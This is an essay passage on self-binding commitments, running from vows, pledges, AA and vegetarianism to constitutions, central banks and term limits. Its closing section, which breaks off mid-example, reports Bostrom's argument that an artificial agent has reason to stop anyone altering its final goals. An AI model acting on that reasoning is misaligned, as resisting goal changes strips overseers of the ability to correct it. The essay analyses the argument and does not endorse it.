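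The year of waiting screens out men who don't want the life. It may also change what the others want, as Aristotle would expect from a year of practice. The Erie Benedictines' *The Procedure for Receiving Members* (2026) describes the spiritual life as "a complete reordering of our values". If the monks who take the vow are content, we can't tell whether the year changed them or the men who didn't want the life had left. The same problem affects every comparison between people who take a pledge and people who don't.

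The abbot Philip Lawrence notes that monks took no temporary vows in Benedict's time or for centuries afterwards. A novice therefore went straight from the novitiate to a lifelong commitment, which he chose with values that the monastery had spent a year shaping. He knew far more about monastic life than when he arrived, but he may have been less able to judge it as an outsider would.

### Promises and contracts with oneself

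A monk can't release himself from his vow, because he makes it to God. Schelling noted that a promise to oneself lacks this protection. A woman who promises herself that she will write every morning could apparently cancel the promise whenever she would rather sleep.

The philosopher Allen Habib nevertheless defends such promises as genuine in *Promises to the Self* (2009). One reason to agree is that cancelling a promise takes more than wanting to be free of it. If the woman turns off her alarm half asleep, she seems to have broken her promise rather than released herself from it. But she could still cancel it over breakfast, after thinking it through. A promise to oneself may therefore protect against impulses better than against a considered change of mind.

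Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that when a person's existing reasons don't settle what to do, she can create a further reason by an act of will. This kind of commitment need not involve a promise. A woman with equally good reasons to stay with her partner or to leave might commit herself to him, and his needs would then count for more in her decisions. Broome, who denies that decisions create reasons, would presumably object here too. Even if Chang is right, a new reason need not bring a new desire, since a committed partner can still be attracted to someone else.

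Cheshire Calhoun questions whether everyone needs commitments. In *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), she argues that a committed person, unlike someone who merely intends to carry on, is prepared to keep her intention even when later events or feelings would otherwise justify dropping it. Calhoun thinks commitment suits some people, while others live well with plans they are more willing to drop.

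Some people write their promises to themselves as contracts. *Bound* (Emens, 2025) examines signed documents that people call contracts but don't expect a court to enforce. A bestselling guide to overcoming writer's block includes one that commits the signer to twelve weeks of exercises. Another, which Oprah Winfrey offered to smokers, expressly carries no penalty apart from the effects on the signer's health and self-worth. Emens argues that such a contract makes a person stop and think, records what she decided and helps her plan. It may also help form an identity, because a smoker who signs commits herself to becoming a nonsmoker.

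Emens's evidence for self-contracts comes from enthusiastic users, not from trials. Research on employment contracts offers indirect evidence that people feel bound by unenforceable terms. Many employees who learn that a clause against joining a competitor has no legal force still say they would consider it when deciding whether to take a better job. They may want to keep their word, but they may also fear a quarrel with their employer.

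Emens also draws on the question-behaviour effect, in which people become more likely to do something after predicting whether they will. In one study, asking people about flossing seven times a week increased flossing more than asking about two or eight times, perhaps because a daily routine is easier to picture. But drug users also took more drugs after answering a question about their intentions. A contract that worked only by making an act easier to picture would therefore not favour what the signer thinks best.

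In 2016 Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 tests of the question-behaviour effect and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They found little support for the leading explanations, including the one Emens considers best supported, that people act to avoid the discomfort of being inconsistent. So even if signing a contract with oneself works, it is unclear whether it works by making people want to keep their word.

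### Virginity pledges

In 1993 American churches began asking teenagers to publicly pledge to abstain from sex until marriage. More than 2.5 million had done so by the time Bearman and Brückner analysed a national survey in *Promising the Future* (2001). They found that pledgers started having sex much later than other teenagers, even after adjusting for religion, family and school. In POV's *Interviews*, Bearman put the delay at about 18 months.

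The pledge had no effect where nobody else had taken it, or where more than about 30% of students had. Bearman and Brückner concluded that it works as an identity, which matters to a teenager only while it sets her apart. If pledgers were mainly afraid of being caught, one would expect the effect to grow as more of their classmates took the pledge. But selection could also explain the pattern, because students who pledge in a school where few others do may be unusually determined.

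Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, used the same survey but dealt with selection more carefully. The sample was teenagers aged 15 or over who, in 1995, had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. By the following year, 289 of them reported a pledge. These teenagers already differed from the rest before pledging. For example, 64% went to church at least weekly, compared with 36% of those who didn't go on to pledge, and they were more likely to expect to feel guilty about sex.

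Rosenbaum therefore matched each pledger with up to three similar teenagers who had not pledged, 645 in all. The matched groups did not differ significantly on any of 128 earlier characteristics, including religion and attitudes to sex and birth control. The table compares them five years after the pledge, when their median age was 22.

| Outcome | Pledgers | Matched nonpledgers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
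|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried and had had sex | 53.3% | 57.1% | −3.8 points (−10.7 to 3.1) |
| Age at first sex | 21.2 | 20.7 | 0.5 years (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.09 | 1.20 | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.02) |
| Always used a condom in the past year | 23.9% | 34.5% | −10.6 points (−16.1 to −5.1) |

Selection appears to explain most of the difference that earlier studies attributed to the pledge. The matched comparison is consistent with a small delay in first sex, but its confidence interval excludes a delay of 18 months. The comparison may also understate the effect somewhat, because teenagers who had taken a pledge and disowned it before the second survey were counted as nonpledgers.

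Pledgers were also less likely to use condoms, although the groups had similar attitudes to birth control beforehand. Bearman and Brückner had found something similar at first intercourse, and they found it hard to imagine someone pledging virginity while carrying a condom. Like the pawnshop borrowers who refused instalments, pledgers may have been too sure of themselves to take precautions.

Five years after pledging, 82% of the pledgers said they had never pledged. Some may have forgotten, and others may have been embarrassed. Either way, few still saw themselves as having made the promise, so it was unlikely to be shaping their identity. The abbot kept the document recording the vows of Benedict's monks, which would have made those vows harder to deny.

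Steven Martino and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reached a more favourable conclusion in 2008. They estimated that 34% of pledgers had sex within three years, compared with 42% of similar teenagers who had not pledged. Martino warned in RAND's *Virginity Pledges May Help Postpone Intercourse Among Youth* (2008) that pledges made under pressure are unlikely to help. After Rosenbaum's paper appeared, the leader of the RAND study defended the narrower claim that pledges work for some teenagers (RAND, *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens*, 2009).

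The two results are compatible if the pledge delays sex for some teenagers but the effect soon fades. Neither study shows that pledgers wanted sex less. Rosenbaum also cites a Californian study in which teenagers who privately resolved to wait were more likely to abstain, while those who made a formal pledge were not. Selection may explain that too, but the study doesn't support the idea that the public ceremony matters most.

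### Covenant marriage

Covenant marriage adds a legal restriction to the wedding vows by making couples wait two years for a divorce. In Louisiana, couples who choose it must also have counselling before the wedding, according to National Catholic Register's *Shoring Up the Marriage Covenant*. They can divorce sooner only for adultery, a felony conviction, abandonment or abuse.

The best data come from the *Marriage Matters Panel Survey of Newlywed Couples, 1998-2004, Louisiana* (Nock, Sanchez and Wright, 2012), which followed covenant and standard couples in 17 parishes (counties). The response rate was 49% in the first round, then 85% and 92% in later rounds. Covenant couples tend to be more religious and less likely to have lived together before the wedding, both of which are associated with a lower risk of divorce. Their marriages would therefore probably last longer even if the law had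 no effect.

Brown, Sanchez and colleagues used these data to test whether a covenant protects couples who lived together before marrying, a group that divorces more often. They found no such protection. Once they accounted for the couples' backgrounds and relationships, living together first no longer predicted divorce or unhappiness, so selection explained most of its apparent harm. The study does not show how much selection contributes to any difference between covenant and standard marriages.

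The waiting period makes divorce rates even harder to interpret. Suppose a covenant couple separate after three years and must wait two more to divorce. Researchers would still count them as married in the fourth year, when a standard couple who separated on the same day might already be divorced. A study that lasts only a few years can therefore record fewer divorces among covenant couples even if their marriages break down just as often.

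Covenant marriage mainly makes divorce harder for couples who want one. The counselling might also change how some spouses feel about each other, but couples get it together with the stricter divorce rules, so researchers can't use the surveys to separate the two effects. To show that the covenant changed what couples wanted, they would need to find that covenant couples were less likely to want a divorce, not just less likely to get one.

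### A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income

Giving What We Can, a charity, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. It can't fine those who stop, and it doesn't require them to report their donations. Whether people follow through therefore depends mostly on how much they care about giving or about keeping their word.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated the share of pledgers who record any donations t years after pledging as

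P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ.

In the first year, when t is 0, the share is 59.4%. It falls to about 44% after one year and about 29% after five. The curve then levels off just below 28%, although the data cover only ten years. People who keep recording donations give about the same amount each year, roughly $8,500 on average, so the decline comes from people who stop recording donations, not from smaller gifts.

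Some pledgers give without recording it. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, several say they have kept the pledge for years and hardly ever report. Whitfield surveyed pledgers with no recorded donations in 2023, and 28 of the 48 who answered said they had given. Only about 10% of those surveyed replied, however. When Giving What We Can followed up with 50 of the people who hadn't replied, six gave a figure, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount.

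If the people who didn't reply had mostly stopped giving, only about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. The rest had not necessarily abandoned the pledge for good, since most people who answered the follow-up planned to give later or said they had no income that year.

Whitfield also estimated how much of the money people would have given anyway. Surveys asked pledgers what they would have donated if they had never come across Giving What We Can, and Whitfield assumed that those who didn't answer had been influenced half as much as those who did. By this estimate, the organisation caused about 33% of pledge donations, and selection would explain the rest. The estimate is uncertain because people find such questions hard to answer. It also includes the effect of everything the organisation does, not just the pledge.

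Comparing pledgers with people who never pledged is less informative. *EA Survey 2018 Series* found that members of Giving What We Can reported average donations of $14,848 in 2017, compared with a little over $9,000 among other respondents. Half of the members gave less than $2,891, so a few large donors raised their average. People with high incomes were also much more likely to keep the pledge, so some of those who broke it may have done so more because they lacked money than because they lacked commitment.

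Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. It also found that people who took a temporary trial pledge before the 10% pledge are much more likely to stay than the average pledger. The trial raises the same question as Benedict's novitiate. It may have helped people form a habit of giving, or those who disliked giving may have stopped when the trial ended.

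Making a pledge more public does not necessarily put more pressure on people to keep it. In the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett promoted, billionaires publicly promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* reports that only one living couple has given away half. The combined wealth of the 32 original American signers who are still billionaires has grown by 283%. Because signers can still give the money away in their wills, nobody can yet say that they have broken their promise.

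### Alcoholics Anonymous

Members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) meet to help one another stay sober, and many introduce themselves as alcoholics even after years without a drink. In a 2020 Cochrane review, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri examined 27 studies covering 10,565 people. In the trials that provided the strongest evidence, therapists followed a manual that encouraged patients to attend AA. After a year, about 42% of these patients had stayed completely abstinent, compared with 35% of those in other treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42).

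Selection doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. It remains a problem for studies that compare people who attend AA with people who don't. But the trials measured the effect of encouraging attendance, which may differ from the effect of attending, because some patients ignored the encouragement and others went to AA without it.

Humphreys and colleagues addressed this in 2014 by looking only at the extra attendance that random assignment had produced. In five trials, this extra attendance led to more days without alcohol. Encouraging a further group of patients, many of whom already attended AA, to go more often made no clear difference. The evidence that AA itself helps is therefore good, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone.

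How AA helps is less certain. In a 2012 analysis, Kelly and colleagues found that much of its benefit was associated with changes in members' friendships and greater confidence that they could stay sober in social situations. Changes in friendships could help a member stay sober even if she wants alcohol as much as before. If she stops seeing the friends she drank with, she has fewer opportunities to drink. She may also have to tell her new friends if she relapses, which gives her another reason not to drink.

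AA's own literature does promise a change of desire. The book *Alcoholics Anonymous* (1939) says members will "seldom be interested in liquor", but also that sobriety is "a daily reprieve" that depends on continued spiritual effort. On this account, even a member who has lost the desire to drink shouldn't trust the change to last without meetings. The studies of drugs for drinking measured craving directly, but the abstinence results don't show whether AA members' cravings fade.

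### Calling someone a voter

Alcoholics Anonymous gives people months or years to adopt a new identity, but in 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that changing a few words in a survey could greatly increase voter turnout. Just before an election, they asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". Among 133 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was about 96% in the first group and 82% in the second. Among 214 people in New Jersey the following year, it was 90% and 79%.

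These differences are surprisingly large for such a small change, given that calls about when and how people would vote had raised turnout by only about 4 points among those they reached. In 2016 Alan Gerber and colleagues published a much larger experiment, run before primary elections in three states, and found no advantage for the noun. Bryan and colleagues replied that few people cared about those primaries, so being a voter in them was not an identity worth claiming. Gerber and two colleagues then tried again in conditions meant to meet these objections, and in 2018 they again reported no effect.

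In 2019 Bryan and two other researchers reanalysed data from the 2016 study and argued that the result depended on how Gerber and colleagues had set up the analysis. The wording may therefore matter in some elections. But an effect of more than ten points now looks unlikely, and the small samples in the original studies could have exaggerated the effect. Even the original results show only that more people voted, not that anyone came to want to vote for its own sake.

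In a similar 2012 experiment on temptation, Vanessa Patrick and Henrik Hagtvedt asked 30 women to resist lapses in a health goal by telling themselves "I don't", "I can't" or "no". After ten days, eight of the ten women who said "I don't" were still using their strategy, compared with one of the ten who said "I can't" and three of the ten who said "no". "I don't" sounds more like a description of oneself than a rule imposed from outside. The groups were again small, so the result is only suggestive.

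An identity can also make failure harder to bear. In 2020 Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that young children who had heard about "being helpers" were more easily discouraged after their attempts to help went wrong than children who had heard about "helping". If a child thinks of herself as a helper, a failed attempt may look like evidence that she isn't one. Someone who has just declared herself a nonsmoker may see her next cigarette the same way. Ainslie would expect much the same of a person who treats every lapse as a precedent.

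### Moral vegetarians and disgust

Vegetarians offer better evidence that an identity can change what people want. In 1997 Paul Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal products. Rozin and colleagues call it moralisation when a matter of taste becomes a matter of right and wrong.

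Disgust is closer to a change of desire than anything in the studies of pledges, because a person who feels sick at the thought of bacon doesn't need a rule against eating it. But Rozin and colleagues also asked how much people liked meat, and, contrary to their prediction, the moral and health vegetarians liked it about equally. Some moral vegetarians may still enjoy the taste while being repelled by where it comes from.

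The comparison also can't show whether the moral beliefs or the disgust came first. People who are easily disgusted might find moral arguments against meat more convincing. Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested this in 2003 and found that moral vegetarians were not unusually prone to disgust in general. They concluded that the moral beliefs probably produce the disgust at meat. This makes it less likely that a general proneness to disgust leads people to moral vegetarianism, but people who already disliked meat may still have found it easier to become vegetarians.

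Studies that follow people over time are more useful here. Elisa Becker and Natalia Lawrence tracked people for six months and reported in 2021 that those whose disgust at meat increased tended to eat less of it. The disgust may have led them to eat less, or eating less may have made meat seem stranger and more unpleasant.

In a randomised trial, Jared Piazza and colleagues asked meat eaters to pledge to give up meat for 28 days. The pledgers ate less meat than a control group during that time, but a month after the pledge ended the groups no longer differed. The pledge therefore seems to have failed the removal test. A month may be too short to produce a lasting change, as it was for most people in the gym trials, or people may need to accept a moral reason before abstaining changes how they feel about meat.

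Most people who give up meat eventually go back to it. In a 2014 survey of more than 11,000 American adults, the research organisation Faunalytics found about five former vegetarians or vegans for every current one. Other research suggests that people with ethical motives keep to the diet longer than those with health motives. This might be because they are disgusted by meat, have a stronger wish to act on their principles, or fear what their vegetarian friends would think.

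Meat grown from animal cells without slaughter could help distinguish between these explanations, because it removes much of the moral objection but keeps the taste. In a 2017 survey, Matti Wilks and Clive Phillips found that vegetarians and vegans saw more benefits in such meat than meat eaters did, but were less willing to try it. If they abstained only for moral reasons, we would expect many to welcome the chance to eat meat again. Their reluctance suggests that many no longer want it, although some may have always disliked meat or doubted that this kind was free of animal suffering. A tasting would be a better test than a survey, especially if people could choose in private whether to eat the meat.

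## Whether a constitution is self-binding

Unlike a monk's vow, which binds only the monk, a constitution also binds people who voted against it and people born long after the vote. Many political theorists have still compared constitutions to vows, arguing that a people can use a constitution to protect itself from its own later decisions.

### The people drunk and the people sober

Elster opens his chapter on constitutions with a passage from Spinoza, who compared a king's fundamental laws to the order Ulysses gave his crew. Kings tell their judges to apply the law even against the king, so a judge who refuses a later unlawful command is carrying out the king's lasting wishes. The comparison works well for a king because the same person gives both orders.

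In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster came close to making the same claim about whole societies. He suggested, for example, that voters protect themselves against their own impulsiveness by electing representatives for fixed terms. If they could recall representatives at any time, policy would keep changing direction. Other institutions seem to work the same way. An entrenched clause, which an ordinary majority can't repeal, stops voters in a panic from quickly abolishing the right it protects. A constitutional court enforces such limits, much as the crew kept Ulysses tied to the mast, and an independent central bank prevents ministers who face an election from setting interest rates.

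Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should still have so much power over people. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, quotes Holmes's summary of the traditional answer: "A constitution is Peter sober while the electorate is Peter drunk." Holmes prefers a milder comparison, with people who give up some choices to get what they want in other matters. For example, someone might put her alarm clock across the room so that she has to get up to turn it off, and workers might earn more if the law stops them from accepting less than a minimum wage.

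The minimum wage is different from the alarm clock, though, because even a worker with perfect self-control could benefit from it. It protects her from other workers who would accept less.

### Why a government might want its hands tied

The clearest case for binding a government doesn't depend on anyone's passions. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that never changes its aims and still ends up with needless inflation. They assume that

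u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive number. Unemployment therefore falls below u* only when inflation is higher than people expected, for instance because they have already agreed their wages.

Suppose u* is 5% and λ is one half. For the government, each percentage point of unemployment adds 8 to the loss, and inflation adds half the square of its rate. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the problem arises.

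| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government creates | Unemployment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 32 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 48 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 56 |

If people expect stable prices, the government can reduce its loss from 40 to 32 by creating 4% inflation. If they expect 4%, stopping inflation would raise its loss from 48 to 56. So it creates 4% whatever they expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4%, and the government ends up with a loss of 48. Unemployment is no lower than with stable prices. A government that could make inflation impossible would have a loss of only 40.

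Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result is "not due to myopia". The government gives the future its proper weight and wants the same things throughout. But by the time it decides whether to keep its promise, people have formed their expectations and acted on them. Unlike Ulysses, whose desires would change when he heard the song, this government needs to be bound because other people can predict what it will do.

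The same thing happens on a flood plain. A government may prefer that nobody builds there, but once houses exist it will build dams to protect them. People who foresee the dams build the houses. Announcing that there will be no dams won't deter them, so the government has to forbid people to build houses there.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them. They suggest a two-year delay before changes to the rules take effect, much as the doctors in Denver had to wait two weeks to get their letters back. But fixed rules can stop a government from responding to a sudden crisis. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) explains that later research therefore focused on institutions instead. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area gave control of monetary policy to independent central banks with a target for stable prices.

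In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. But Adam Posen argued that countries with strong opposition to inflation, especially from their financial sectors, tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. If he is right, part of the apparent benefit comes from selection, as it did with virginity pledges.

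Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in 1995. A government that would break a promise about inflation might also break its promise to leave the bank alone, so delegation only moves the problem. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three governors of a legally independent central bank between July 2019 and March 2021, and he pressed for lower interest rates. In October 2022, inflation was above 85% in Turkey, compared with under 11% in the euro area. Independence can still help if interfering with the bank is slower or more embarrassing than cutting interest rates, but the law alone doesn't guarantee that it will be.

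### Elster changes his mind

By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster no longer thought that self-binding was the essence of making a constitution. He credits the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

One of his reasons is that a society isn't divided in the way a person is. He had treated the self that plans ahead as the one entitled to restrain the others, although Schelling doubted even that. A society contains groups with different interests, and none of them has a natural claim to speak for the whole. A group that writes the rules may simply be protecting itself from the rest. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg argued that politicians drafting a constitution tend to favour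 a strong court when they expect to lose power, because the court would protect them from the next government.

The same problem arises between generations. Elster noted in 1979 that each generation would like to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. Thomas Jefferson thought the dead had no right to govern the living, and calculated in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

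But governments do sometimes bind themselves. In May 1997, less than a week after winning a large majority, Britain's new Labour government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Labour would be the first government to lose that power, and it expected to govern for years. It wanted people to believe its promises about inflation, the motive Kydland and Prescott's model predicts. The change also bound later governments that had never agreed to it, so Seip's description and Elster's earlier one each fit part of the case.

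### Judges and disputed judgements

Even if a people tries to bind itself with a constitution, it may have to rely on judges to enforce it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that this undermines the comparison with Ulysses. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) traces the objection to two differences between Ulysses's crew and a court.

Ulysses knew that his judgement would be worse near the Sirens. But citizens who disagree about, say, whether free speech includes unlimited spending on elections may all be thinking clearly. If the majority that adopted the constitution held one view and a majority today holds another, we have no reason to assume that the earlier majority was thinking more clearly.

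The crew also had an exact order, whereas judges have to interpret phrases such as "freedom of speech". Waldron illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend his car keys. If the drinker's child falls ill during the party, the friend, not the drinker, must decide whether to give them back. A majority that gives judges the last word about rights has likewise handed over a disputed judgement rather than bound itself.

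Waldron accepts that crowds panic, but says panics are short, so a compulsory delay would deal with them without giving judges the last word. He also rejects the assumption that majorities will prey on minorities if nobody stops them, which is the weakest part of his case. Consani points out that if everything is open to a vote, a majority that strips a minority of its rights is still acting democratically. Waldron limits his argument to good-faith disagreement, but someone has to decide whether the majority is acting in good faith.

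Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also rule out parliaments, which Waldron wants to defend. Members of parliament are a small minority, they often disagree with most voters, and they use their own judgement. If they can govern on behalf of a people, then a people can keep control without giving exact orders. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, while most voters can't dismiss a constitutional judge. The reply is more convincing where judges serve limited terms or where voters can amend the constitution after a ruling they dislike.

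### Rules that make decisions possible

Another reply defenders make is that constitutions also give people powers they would otherwise lack. As Kis explains Holmes's argument, a collection of individuals can't decide anything together until they settle how to decide. If the losing side could reopen the voting rules after each vote, no decision would last. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which restricts how people combine words but also lets them communicate.

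Waldron agrees that people need a procedure but denies that choosing one is precommitment. Ulysses wanted to prevent a particular act, whereas people who adopt majority voting accept whatever the majority decides. Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, so people may choose one partly to block the mistakes they would make under another.

Waldron seems right about the meaning of the word. Fixing the date of an election doesn't make later voters more likely to carry out anyone's present plan, apart from the plan to hold elections. But a rule can both restrict choices and make them possible. Presidential term limits stop voters from re-electing a president they like, but also make it harder for that president to ensure that later elections don't matter.

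### How long constitutions last

Elster's other reason for changing his mind was that constitutions might not bind anyone. Someone who wants to stop drinking can give her keys to a person outside the party, but a society has almost nobody outside it who can hold it to its rules. He accepts that international lenders such as the International Monetary Fund can penalize a society for breaking a rule, though they can't make breaking it impossible.

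Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions in independent countries since 1789. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of all constitutions don't last twenty years. Wars and other crises shorten a constitution's life, while broad acceptance at the start and an easy amendment procedure lengthen it.

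A later estimate puts the average at 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson recommended. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones pointed out in 2025 that this figure is a model's prediction, and that observed averages vary widely by region. Constitutions have lasted 43 years on average in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, but only 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Latin American and Caribbean constitutions written since 1945 have already averaged about 31 years, compared with 18 for earlier ones.

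These figures don't measure how firmly a constitution binds. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the 2007 study, but Elkins and colleagues classify its governments as authoritarian throughout. Changing the text made little difference to who held power. Chile, by contrast, kept the constitution of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship when it became a democracy, though with major amendments. A constitution can also last because politicians change it whenever it gets in their way. Mexico has kept its 1917 constitution but amended it hundreds of times.

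If people can't change their constitution in an emergency, they may abandon it altogether, but if they can change it easily, it won't restrain them when they are tempted. This is a difficulty for the view that a constitution is a form of self-binding. Elster observes that framers who make a constitution flexible enough to keep it from becoming a suicide pact may also make it useless for preventing suicide.

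### Presidents who want to stay

Presidential term limits are a clearer test than a constitution's lifespan, because they forbid a specific act at a known time. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) covers presidents around the world since 2000. At least a third of those who reached their limit tried to stay longer. None simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it. Others adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, postponed the election, or installed a successor they hoped to control.

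About a third of the attempts failed, mainly because of popular resistance. Courts rarely stopped a president. The main exception was Colombia, where the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum in 2010 that could have let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he left office. In Bolivia, voters narrowly refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court then ruled that the limit violated his rights. He ran in 2019 and resigned after a disputed result, mass protests and a call from the head of the army to step down. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré tried to have the limit lifted in 2014, and protesters drove him from office within days.

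Term limits did not necessarily restrain every president who left on time. Some were probably tired of the job or sure they would lose. The limits restrained only those who wanted to stay but expected an attempt to fail, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

### Fiscal rules and Germany's debt brake

Many governments also limit their own borrowing. These limits are closer to ordinary self-binding, since a government that borrows too much benefits from the spending now and leaves the cost to later taxpayers. Martin Larch and colleagues at the European Fiscal Board's secretariat found that EU governments have kept to the EU's numerical rules only a little more than half the time. Enforcement has also been weak. In 2003, after France and Germany broke the deficit limit, EU finance ministers suspended the EU's disciplinary procedure against them.

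Countries with fiscal rules tend to borrow less, but thrifty countries may be more willing to adopt a rule. In 2018 Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter pooled results from 30 studies and found that rules appeared to restrain borrowing, though the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for which countries choose to adopt rules. In 2020 Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud found no significant average effect once they accounted for this, although well-designed rules still seemed to help.

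In 2009 Germany added a debt brake to its constitution, which limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, after adjustment for the state of the economy, with an exception for emergencies. The Constitutional Court enforced it in November 2023, when it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The governing coalition collapsed a year later in a dispute over the budget.

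In March 2025 parliament loosened the debt brake by the required two-thirds majority. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP, allowed the states some borrowing and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had defended the brake during the election campaign. His party and its allies passed the change in the outgoing parliament, a month after the election, because parties that might have blocked it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

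Supporters argued that Germany had to rearm because of Russia's war in Ukraine and growing doubts about American protection. If they were right, the government resembled Schelling's smoker, who has good reason to drop his resolution when he learns that he is dying. But a tempted government will also find good reasons, and most of these facts were known before the election. The two-thirds rule forced the parties to negotiate but did not make them wait for the newly elected parliament.

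### What enforces a rule from inside the group

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explained how a constitution could hold without an outside enforcer. To stay in power, a ruler needs the support, or at least the obedience, of enough citizens. If citizens expect one another to resist a violation, the ruler has reason not to commit one. Economists call such a constitution self-enforcing.

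Suppose a president cancels an election, and two groups of citizens can restore it only if both resist. Each group loses 1 by resisting and gains 3 if the election is restored. If a group thinks the other will resist with probability p, it expects a net gain of 3p − 1 from resisting, so it resists if p is above one third. If p is 0.9 for both groups, both resist, and a president who foresees this will hold the election. If p is 0.2 for both, neither resists, even though they want the election just as much.

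A written constitution can help by setting a limit that both groups recognise. Citizens may disagree about whether a president has become too powerful, but they can all see when one stays for a third term. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules for a similar reason, and Ainslie's drinker finds it easier to defend a rule against all drinking than a rule against drinking too much.

Weingast also considers a ruler who takes from one group and shares the proceeds with another. The favoured group then has little reason to resist unless it expects to need the other's help later. Elkins and colleagues build on this account. In their model, a president weighs how strongly others will defend the constitution before deciding whether to obey, amend or replace it. The failed attempts to evade term limits also fit this account, since popular resistance stopped more presidents than judges did.

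But people who expect others to resist don't always join in. In 2019 Davide Cantoni and colleagues reported an experiment with university students in Hong Kong before an annual pro-democracy march. When students learned that more of their fellow students planned to march than they had thought, they became less likely to march themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. The result casts doubt on a simple version of Weingast's account, though such a march differs from a struggle over whether a president stays in power.

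A self-enforcing constitution restricts a president's options without changing the president's desires. A president may still want a third term, but the penalty for seeking one could be losing power in an uprising. For citizens, the constitution works more like one of Ainslie's personal rules, which a person keeps because she expects a lapse to weaken her later resolve. In both cases the penalty depends on expectations, so it can disappear when expectations change, even if nobody's desires do.

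For this to work, citizens must care enough about stopping violations to accept the burden of resisting, but they don't all have to love the constitution. Someone who thinks term limits are foolish may still defend them if she fears what a president would do without them. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of American voters put democratic principles ahead of their party or preferred policies when choosing a candidate. If voters care that little, the value of resisting in the example could fall from 3 to below 1, and neither group would resist even if it were sure the other would.

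A constitution that lasts in this way therefore restricts officeholders' options, but the restriction depends on citizens sharing some preferences. It can restrain a president, a party or a narrow majority. If nearly all citizens wanted to abandon it, and knew that the others did too, Weingast's account includes nothing that would stop them.

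## The argument over using human evidence to predict artificial agents

A president who wants a third term has a reason to refuse a pill that would remove the wish, because after taking it he would stop trying to stay in office. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the same point about artificial agents. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from altering them. This is his argument for goal-content integrity, and it doesn't apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns of a better means.

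The argument is part of what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means, such as better technology and more resources, help with almost any goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. Survival is another such means, but Bostrom thinks that keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic for software. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little if someone deletes one copy, provided another keeps pursuing the same goal.

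Bostrom describes four kinds of case in which artificial agents would work towards a new final value, as Callard's music student does. Without these exceptions, the argument would imply that artificial agents might restrict their options or make resolutions, but would never work towards a new final value.

### When an agent would change its own goals

The most important exception for self-binding concerns trust. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. A supplier offers it enough steel for 50 paperclips now, in return for later work that would take the time the agent needs to make 30. Once the agent has the steel, it will skip the work because it can make more paperclips that way. The supplier foresees this and keeps the steel.

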